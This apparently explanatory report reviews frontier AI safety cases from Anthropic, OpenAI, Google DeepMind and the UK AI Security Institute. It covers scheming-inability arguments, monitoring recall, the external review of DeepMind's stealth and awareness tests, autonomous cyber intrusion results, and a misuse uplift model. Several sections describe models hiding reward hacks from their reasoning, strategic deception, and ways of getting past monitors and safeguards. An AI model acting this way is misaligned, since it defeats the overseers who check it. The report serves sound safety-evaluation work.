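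METR (2025) also assessed whether it had received adequate information and whether Anthropic's redactions were acceptable. It found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Outsiders therefore know where evidence was redacted, but they can't judge that evidence.

Bowman and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus on difficult questions. The report describes the situation in the summer of 2025 and deals only briefly with models after Opus 4. By the time it appeared in late October, part of the gap was due to the report's age. A developer that releases models every few months will find such gaps hard to avoid unless reviews get much faster.

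The exercise led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats and to change its training so that the model's written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. Reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A year earlier, Grosse had identified the same weakness in the incentives sketch, noting that a scratchpad might not show everything. Anthropic was now trying to fix this weakness through training rather than only listing it as a limitation. Measuring whether the training worked remains difficult.

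### The reports of 2026

The pilot identified no other developer with a complete case of this kind. By 2026 Anthropic was producing risk reports regularly, so the lack of worked examples was no longer a problem. Reviewing the redactions also became routine. In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to certain customers, Anthropic says it will ask all internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

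Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats sabotage as the first of its threats from autonomous models. Its argument about sabotage starts with a claim about "prior expectations", meaning what one should expect of a model before looking at its test results. This claim is based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. A separate claim covers the alignment assessment.

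An entire 2024 sketch was about training incentives. The February report uses them as one of three supports for one claim, which is a more realistic role. Grosse's open questions about scratchpads and about the step from training to real use matter less when the conclusion does not depend on this argument alone, but anyone who wants to give the incentives more weight will still have to answer those questions.

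If experts struggle to create a subtly misaligned model on purpose, training is perhaps less likely to create one by accident, which supports the claim that such models are rare. But developers also need realistic misaligned models to test their detection methods, as Goldowsky-Dill pointed out, so the same difficulty weakens the claim that Anthropic would notice one. The difficulty of making them may also become less reassuring over time, since researchers might get better at it, or future training might produce such models in ways nobody has tried.

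Experience with earlier models also provides weaker evidence about a new model the more it differs from them. The evidence is weakest after a large jump in ability, when the developer most needs reassurance.

On alignment, the February report makes a finer distinction than the pilot's summary did. It claims that the models have no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but allows for limited misalignment that depends on context. Such a model might behave badly in certain situations without pursuing any lasting aim. This is less alarming than scheming, but evaluators have to come across the situations that trigger the behaviour to detect it, so even a long series of good results can't rule out an untested trigger.

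The Mythos Preview report defines the threat by a model's access inside an organisation. A model with powerful tools could exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so raise the risk of serious harm later. Because Anthropic already used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, general release was no longer a good marker of when the risk begins. Internal use gives a model access to the code and data that shape its successors, so an assessment made only at public release would miss the period when this kind of sabotage matters most.

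Between the 2024 sketches and these reports, Anthropic made the most progress on procedure. It now has a repeatable format, a clearer account of the threat and outside reviewers who check what it withholds. It made less progress on scientific questions, such as whether a model has hidden goals. Anthropic still relies on judgement to answer that, based on behaviour, experience and reasoning about training, and the answer matters more as the company uses Claude more internally.

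### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI begins a stage earlier than Anthropic did in the pilot, with reinforcement learning runs that are about to start or already under way. A safety case for training therefore has to hold while the model is still changing. The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

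OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it finds the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match when models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. This is the broadest gap OpenAI names, and it implies that evidence about one model may not hold for the next, even if the safeguards stay the same. The company says it is working on a framework to codify its practices, which would make the cases more consistent but would not by itself solve this scientific problem.

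According to Bu, the technical part asks for evidence about three layers of protection.

| Layer | What OpenAI asks for | What this would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Automated and human review of training data; better-tuned graders; AI agents that find and repair flawed training tasks; tracking of whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them | Whether the resulting model has the aims its developer intended |
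| Containment | Several layers of security around the sandbox, the closed environment where the model runs, and the infrastructure beneath it; continuous attempts to break through them | Whether a more capable model could find a way out that the testers missed |
| Monitoring | A system that catches a high share of known kinds of misaligned behaviour; time limits for responding to urgent alerts | How well it catches kinds that nobody has seen before |

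Repairing flawed tasks is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was for. OpenAI is trying to remove the incentive that Grosse proposed to measure. The two approaches would work well together, because a developer that has repaired its tasks still needs to check whether any remaining tasks reward deception.

The monitoring requirement depends on recall, the share of real cases that a monitor catches. Recall is hard to measure because the developer has to know how many cases there were, including those the monitor missed. A developer could plant 200 examples of bad behaviour and find that the monitor catches 196, a recall of 98%. But that figure may not hold for a model that misbehaves in a new way, or one that recognises a planted example and waits. Grosse's model organisms have the same limitation. OpenAI asks for high recall on known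 kinds of misalignment, which a developer can test, and leaves unknown kinds to containment and the other layers.

Under the guidelines, if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the affected training run pauses automatically. A developer also needs a plan for pausing every relevant run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and internal oversight bodies must be able to read it. The senior leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

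OpenAI also wants developers to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, explains in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* that a developer might have used the model to generate data or grade other models before discovering the problem. The developer should be able to find all such uses and undo their effects. Anthropic also worries that a misaligned model could influence later models in this way. It estimates in its reports how likely a model is to do so, while OpenAI asks for the records needed to undo the effects. Such records would also help Anthropic's argument, because damage that a developer can trace and reverse is less likely to end in catastrophe.

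The rules for investigations could produce some of the evidence that sketch writers lack. Developers must keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing one element of training to see whether the behaviour disappears (ablation) or by running the model again to see what it does (resampling). Employees can apply for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model. These would show misalignment that arose on its own, which is more realistic than anything a red team builds. The developer must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the conclusions once the investigation ends.

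The guidelines, as Bu describes them, contain no figure for adequate recall and no maximum acceptable risk. They also don't call for evidence from inside the model, such as the features in Grosse's sketch. The dissenting report has to include an independent estimate of the risk, but each senior reviewer decides whether that estimate is low enough. That may be reasonable while the science is immature, but it means two careful reviewers could agree on every fact in a case and still disagree about whether to continue the run.

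OpenAI had a practical reason to think about stopping rules. IT Home reports that the company paused training its latest models at almost the same time, amid growing reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into effect and expected to revise them.

Guidelines for training don't cover misuse by the public or most questions about released models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers more of a model's life. It relies on sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

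*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted article on ai-today.org, describes a proposal by OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but it has not yet specified the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

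## Which gaps does Google DeepMind name in its scheming case, and which did outside reviewers add?

Google DeepMind's safety case addresses one danger with one short argument, so outsiders can check it step by step. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and they list reasons why they might be wrong. In April 2026, outside reviewers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues added more reasons in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

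### The argument

The case concerns two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out the details of the setting it runs in and to use them. Stealth is its ability to get around oversight. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the central idea: a model needs basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, which are the three threats the company expects to matter most. The full argument has two premises and a conclusion:

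1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The first premise is that a model needs both sufficient stealth and sufficient awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. Together they imply that the model won't cause severe harm by scheming, so anyone who doubts that conclusion must doubt at least one premise.

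The "or" in the second premise means that Phuong and colleagues have in effect made two arguments, one about stealth and one about situational awareness, and either would be enough. The case could still hold for a later model that understood its situation well but could not hide what it did. But having two arguments helps only if both abilities are necessary for severe harm. If a model could do severe harm without situational awareness, its failures on awareness tests would not support the case.

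Barrett and colleagues trace the support for each premise:

- The need for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The argument assumes that the company will watch its AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight.
- The need for situational awareness comes from earlier work by alignment researchers, which the paper labels expert consensus.
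- The claims about what Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks come from tests. For each ability, the tasks must be a fair stand-in for real scheming, and the model must do badly on them.

The comparison with employees makes it less clear what type of argument this is. Phuong and colleagues call it an inability argument, but part of it depends on oversight, as a control argument does. If Google relaxed its oversight, the case could fail even if the model didn't change.

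### The tests

Phuong and colleagues used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In a typical awareness test, the model works as a software agent on a task that it can't finish until it notices something about its own setup, such as a setting that limits the length of its answers. In the stealth tests, it has to reach a goal without raising suspicion. In one, it does a customer support job where breaking the rules saves time, and a separate system occasionally checks on it. Others involve concealment, automatic monitoring or influence over a person's decision.

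Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests. The influence results were less reassuring, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

Phuong and colleagues wrote that readers should take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and described thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". They expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. That period ended in 2025, so the scores are now out of date.

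### The outside review

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The paper's authors came from City St George's, the nonprofit SaferAI and the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, also a nonprofit. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team worked from public documents, unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. Some of the gaps the team found may therefore be gaps in what Google DeepMind published, and the reviewers acknowledge this about several missing documents.

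The outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of the method. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people assessing their own product.

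The first problem was that Phuong and colleagues give examples of severe harm but no threshold for it, and another Google DeepMind paper leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also found "internal deployment" unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees maintain Search, Chrome and Android. The scope affects how much evidence the case needs, because a mistake in software used by billions of people could do far more damage than one in a research group. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or included its tools, memory and monitors.

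The paper's main claim is worded differently in the abstract and the diagram. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm by scheming, while the diagram says the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Because the diagram omits "by scheming", a reader could take the claim to cover accidents or human misuse, which the argument does not address.

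### Does severe harm require both abilities?

The reviewers looked for cases of people causing severe harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed.

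The claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm is false if taken literally, as the CrowdStrike incident shows. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

Both incidents were also accidents, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence against Google DeepMind's premise. The premise concerns deliberate sabotage, and people who cause accidents have no need to hide their intentions. Still, if one ordinary-looking change can do billions of dollars of damage, a saboteur may only need to make the change look like honest work once, and that might take much less than top human-level stealth. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's hidden positions led to a loss of €4.9 billion in 2008. That case is a closer parallel because the trader acted deliberately, although people could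 disagree about how much skill the concealment took.

The support for the awareness premise was also thin. Phuong and colleagues cite two works for it. According to the reviewers, one supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other also discusses failures that don't need situational awareness, such as reward hacking. Further papers measure situational awareness but don't identify the level at which it becomes dangerous.

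Staff could also make up for what the model lacks by giving an agent sensitive information or broad access, so that it no longer has to work out its situation. One group of harm scenarios in the reviewers' analysis starts with an employee's mistake, such as granting an agent too many permissions. Stealth and situational awareness would make these scenarios worse but are not necessary for them, so the risk would remain even if Google DeepMind were right about everything Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. Such accidents strictly fall outside a case about scheming, but they do count against the broader claim in the diagram.

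### What the test results support

For each test, the reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is called a likelihood ratio, and a ratio near one means the result is weak evidence either way. The reviewers published verbal ratings instead of numbers because they found the probabilities too subjective. The two reviewers who did the exercise found it a useful discipline but made little direct use of its results.

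| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks robust top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate support |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak support |
| Current models do not reliably show the aware behaviour these tasks measure | Moderate support |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak support |

An invented example shows why the evidence supports the broad claims less than the narrow ones. Suppose a harmless model fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that could scheme dangerously fails it 10% of the time. The harmless model is 9.5 times as likely to fail, so a failure is good evidence of safety. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models can scheme only with the tools and memory they would have in real use. The test doesn't provide these, so that half fails 95% of the time, as harmless models do.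 Dangerous models now fail 52.5% of the time on average, and a harmless model is only about 1.8 times as likely to fail.

The awareness tests also overlap. Nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two concern a broken tool and information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could fail any of them because it gave up early or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation. Most of the tests last a single session, so they don't measure knowledge an agent might build up over weeks.

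Google DeepMind's claim got meaningful support from only two of the five stealth tests, one on covering up actions and one on getting past an automatic monitor. The customer support test added little support, since a model might do badly on it because of poor planning. The reviewers considered the other two tests weak evidence against the claim, though one of those tests measures persuasion more than stealth.

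The outside reviewers also criticize Google DeepMind for testing the model in isolation. This seems slightly overstated, because by their own account the awareness tests run the model as an agent on a Linux system with access to files. The better objection is that this agent lacks the memory, permissions and colleagues it would have inside Google.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then assembled their objections into counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case does not establish its conclusion. The reviewers did not try to show that severe harm will happen.

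In the first counter-case, the reviewers challenge the use of test results. Google DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging and did not examine the model's internals. The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing behaviour alone. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate. Google later reported results from 50 attempts. Even if all 50 were unsuccessful, that would only show that the success rate is below about 6%.

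However, a claim of inability differs from a claim about rare failures. Someone who has never learned Danish won't give a fluent speech in it on the billionth try. If Google DeepMind could show that the model was similarly incapable, it would not need billions of trials. The test scores alone can't show this, because a model that rarely succeeds and one that never could may both score zero.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. AI can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and tend to trust a system that has been right before. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the system it oversees.

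In the third, the reviewers argue that no set of tests on a product can justify deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, the test results may no longer apply if the company updates the model without careful change control.

### Who named which gap

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and credit ten of them to Google DeepMind.

| Part of the argument | Named by Google DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
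|---|---|---|
| The main claim | None | It covers more kinds of harm than the argument does |
| Severe harm needs both abilities | None | Either ability alone might be enough; the deployment could lower the level needed of each |
| It needs top human-level stealth | Superhuman skill in one field, greater speed or more opportunities could reduce the need for stealth; oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, partly for economic reasons | The paper gives no operational evidence that oversight works |
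| It needs basic situational awareness | None | The deployment could supply the missing information or access; the cited experts do not agree on a level |
| The model lacks stealth | The tests may be too hard or too specific; poor elicitation or sandbagging may have lowered the scores; the human baselines are few and noisy | The tests leave out most of the system around the model |
| The model lacks situational awareness | The tests may be too hard or too specific; poor elicitation or sandbagging may have lowered the scores | The tests are narrow and miss awareness that builds up over time; the pass mark is arbitrary |

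Five of Google DeepMind's ten defeaters concern the comparison with employees, and five concern the tests. Seven of the reviewers' ten concern the main claim or the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. A plausible explanation is that people who design tests know how tests go wrong but have less reason to question the account of the danger their tests are based on. Outsiders who start with how harm might happen are more likely to notice what that account leaves out.

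The gaps the reviewers added partly overlap with those Google DeepMind named. The reviewers count the arbitrary pass mark as their own finding, but they also quote Google DeepMind's admission that thresholds were somewhat arbitrary.

Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sandbag, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule this out, so the case still assumes the model performs honestly. The diagram misleadingly lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise about human oversight. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy, so in practice this premise is also an assumption.

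### A research paper or a deployment decision?

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they say they could not tell whether Google had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but a later version of Google's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers suggested fourteen possible purposes for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

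Some of the reviewers' objections are unfair to a research paper. The reviewers expected a hazard log, numerical risk targets and a formal classification of how critical the system is, which few readers would look for in a paper that introduces a set of tests. They accept that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field, not just Google DeepMind's work, and they praise the company for publishing the argument and the tests.

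Other objections apply whatever the paper's purpose. A claim about severe harm needs a definition of severe harm, even in a research paper. Nine versions of nearly the same test are weaker evidence than nine different tests. Anything labelled as threat modelling should also include threat modelling.

Google's later use of the argument also makes the stricter standard more reasonable. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. (The report lists five stealth tests in one place and four in another.) Its results were similar to those of Gemini 2.5 models, except for clear gains on two awareness challenges and a much lower result on one stealth challenge. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google responded that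 this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

The company was now using the inability argument to discount a worrying finding about a model it had decided to release. It didn't rely on this argument alone. It called its tests of AI research skills the more mature approach to misalignment risk, and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk based on the stealth and awareness tests. Even so, an argument used to discount such a finding in a release report needs better support than one in an exploratory paper. The reviewers' standard was about right for Google's use of the argument six months after the May 2025 paper, though it was harsh for the paper itself.

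Reuse by other companies would raise the same problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes a hypothetical robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The firm could use the Google DeepMind case as part of its own safety case, but the firm's version drops the oversight premise. The paper also raises questions of timing, such as what to do about code already in shipped products. It adds that developers do not currently offer customers safety cases for this use.

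### Google's reports on its 2026 models

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a much broader structure, closer to Anthropic's risk reports than to a single inability argument. Its chapter on loss of control covers threat models, capability thresholds, an overall risk assessment and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. The key assumptions have their own section instead of being embedded in a diagram. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The report also covers AI control, including monitoring and prevention.

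Monitoring will matter more if models become too capable for the inability argument to hold. Google's framework has a second, higher threshold for models that might undermine human control even while people monitor their outputs, including their written reasoning. In 2025 Google judged 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible. It said that, with minor exceptions, it had not based rewards on anything about the reasoning except its length. It also said it did not expect its training to push the model significantly towards hiding its true reasoning.

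The Argon report contains an experiment on what can happen when training does reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, how often the model mentioned its hacks stayed about the same.

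Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

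## Which gaps does the UK AI Security Institute name?

AISI writes mostly about hypothetical models, so its staff can point out gaps in an argument without casting doubt on a product. Three of its sketches cover cyberattacks, misuse by novices and sabotage of AI research. The oldest, the cyber template, argues that a model is too weak to give serious help with an attack. In December 2026, AISI published test results that rule out this argument for two of OpenAI's models.

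### Why AISI took up safety cases

Geoffrey Irving explained the reasons for AISI's safety case programme when it was announced in August 2024. He argued that capability tests were enough to show that models at the time could not cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that more capable models would need other arguments. Developers were also taking different approaches to safety, and a safety case lets each one argue from its own methods.

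Irving listed questions on which researchers disagreed widely: whether capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to control them, whether people could supervise superhuman models even with help from other AI systems, whether mathematical proofs of safety were practical for frontier models, and whether progress would level off before severe risks appeared. Irving saw these disagreements as a reason to start writing sketches straight away.

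The announcement also warned about negative evidence, meaning the failure of a search to find problems. A red team's failure to break a safety measure is reassuring only if the team was skilled and had a good reason to try. Each such search therefore needs its own supporting argument.

Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, argued more broadly for the method and listed open research questions. In a summary for AISI's website, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to word the main claim of a safety case, which notation suits frontier AI, how to quantify confidence, or how far arguments and test results generalise. They also listed the familiar technical questions about elicitation and sandbagging. Wording the main claim was later a problem in Google DeepMind's scheming case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety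 cases* (2025) describes an attempt to quantify confidence in a cyber inability argument, which proved difficult. The attempt used Assurance 2.0, the method that Google DeepMind's reviewers later used.

AISI's alignment team uses safety case sketches to divide up research. Pfau explains that the team breaks a safety case into its assumptions, then tries to turn each one into a research target, either a precise theoretical statement or a clean experiment, so that many researchers can work in parallel.

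### The cyber template, from threat to test score

Goemans and colleagues start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then narrow it in three steps until test results can support it.

The developer begins by choosing risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who looks for security flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test every combination, so the developer tests at least those that need the least skill, and assumes that an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumption is reasonable for people, who usually learn simple skills first, but less safe for AI, whose skills can be uneven. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of OpenAI's models, reports an average success rate of 100% in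 simulated network attacks but only 52% in evasion.

The developer must also have found the right risk models, but some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with government cyber authorities. New kinds of attack are harder to deal with because developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined. For these, the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that the harm might come too fast for this to work and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product, but they leave the answers to a full safety case.

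Next, the developer replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, here one set of capture-the-flag exercises for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. This step assumes that success in the exercises predicts success in real attacks and that the pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well attackers of different skill levels do without the model. Volunteers in an experiment are poor substitutes for real attackers because they don't have the same motives and practical constraints. Scoring skills separately can also miss what a model could do by combining them. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that only the tasks and the pass mark could make the proxy inadequate.

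Finally, the developer runs the tests. Some should involve people using the model, and others should run it as an agent, because an attacker with technical skill could build one. The linking premise is that the tests adequately elicit the model's capabilities. This premise could fail because a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of security flaws that the evaluators don't have, and attackers may keep their best techniques secret. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this with a cautious pass mark, but they don't say how cautious.

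They end with five research questions:

- How can experiments with human participants better represent real attackers?
- How should developers deal with defeaters systematically and decide which matter most?
- How should a safety case count attacks that become larger or more frequent rather than more skilled, or that an AI carries out by itself?
- How can probabilities replace claims that are simply true or false?
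- How can anyone tell whether the analysis is complete?

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues still called autonomous attacks speculative.

### The December 2026 result

Two years later, AISI tested for such attacks directly. Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, its newest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, so a model can succeed only by finding a weakness the builders did not intend. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review.

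AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

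No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons not to read the result as a forecast of attacks by the public. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

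The missing safeguards matter for predicting real attacks, but they don't weaken the evidence against an inability argument, because Goemans and colleagues define inability as a lack of ability "even absent any safeguards". The other two caveats do weaken that evidence, because they are ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Failing an easier test is strong evidence that a model can't carry out a real attack, but passing one is weaker evidence that it can.

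Even so, the cyber template sets a low threshold, since its example claim is only that the model can't raise a novice to apprentice level. With the safeguards off, these models broke into a well-secured network by themselves, so a user might supply little more than the goal. A developer can't plausibly defend the template's claim for either model.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks by it on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with AISI's result. The head start may explain part of the difference, and the two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". A developer might still be able to make the narrower claim that a model can't beat a network with alert defenders, but it would need tests that include such defenders.

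OpenAI uses a different threshold in its safety policy. It rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human guidance, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold.

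### How the misuse example turns effort into risk

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is dangerous without safeguards, which they say makes an inability case impossible. The developer instead argues that evading the safeguards takes so much effort that few people would succeed. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold, T.

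To measure the effort, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

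The developer then feeds these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers and could put *Q* requests per month to an unprotected assistant. The work would take *r*/*Q* months. Safeguards add a delay, *E*(*r*), and the success curve shifts to the right:

*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*

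The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later. Some give up before then. The developer averages the chance of success over the time attackers are willing to spend, multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant. (The published formula for that last quantity uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, which appears to be a misprint.)

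Every number in this example is invented. Fifty people try each year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first half-month and then rises by two percentage points a month. The red team finds that with safeguards, a month's work takes three months.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
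|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 11% | 3% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.08% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Expected damage per year | | $40 million | $1.6 billion | $300 million |

The protected assistant adds $260 million of expected damage a year, so it passes if T is $300 million. But if real attackers are quicker than the red team, and the delay is one month per month of work instead of two, the average chance of success rises to 1.1% and the added damage to $510 million. The assistant then fails. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the premise that the red team is at least as good as the attackers.

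Clymer and colleagues support this premise in more detail than most. In their account, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and excludes anyone with another incentive, such as shares in the company. These measures address Irving's warning about negative evidence.

Several other premises rest on expert assessment alone, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's inputs are cautious. The uplift model also makes six simplifying assumptions. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, although a more useful assistant might attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the assumptions are false but that all "can be made conservative", meaning that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. But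 a company so cautious that it keeps raising false alarms burdens itself for no benefit. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and call for reliable evaluations that don't need so much caution.

The case also has to hold after release, when many more people look for weaknesses. The developer keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues test this plan with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly fail. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer has enough time to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

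### What must carry the case for Astra

The one-month grace period depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as taking more than two weeks, and leave faster threats as an open question. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that speed, an attacker could finish more than a hundred runs in a month. A real attack might take longer, but a safety case for Astra would need evidence of that.

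For cyberattacks, such a case would need these premises:

- The model refuses dangerous requests even when skilled people try repeatedly to get around its training.
- Monitoring recognises an attack, including one spread over several conversations, and stops it within hours.
- OpenAI can tell high-risk users from legitimate security researchers.
- Nobody obtains a copy without safeguards, by theft or through an insider.

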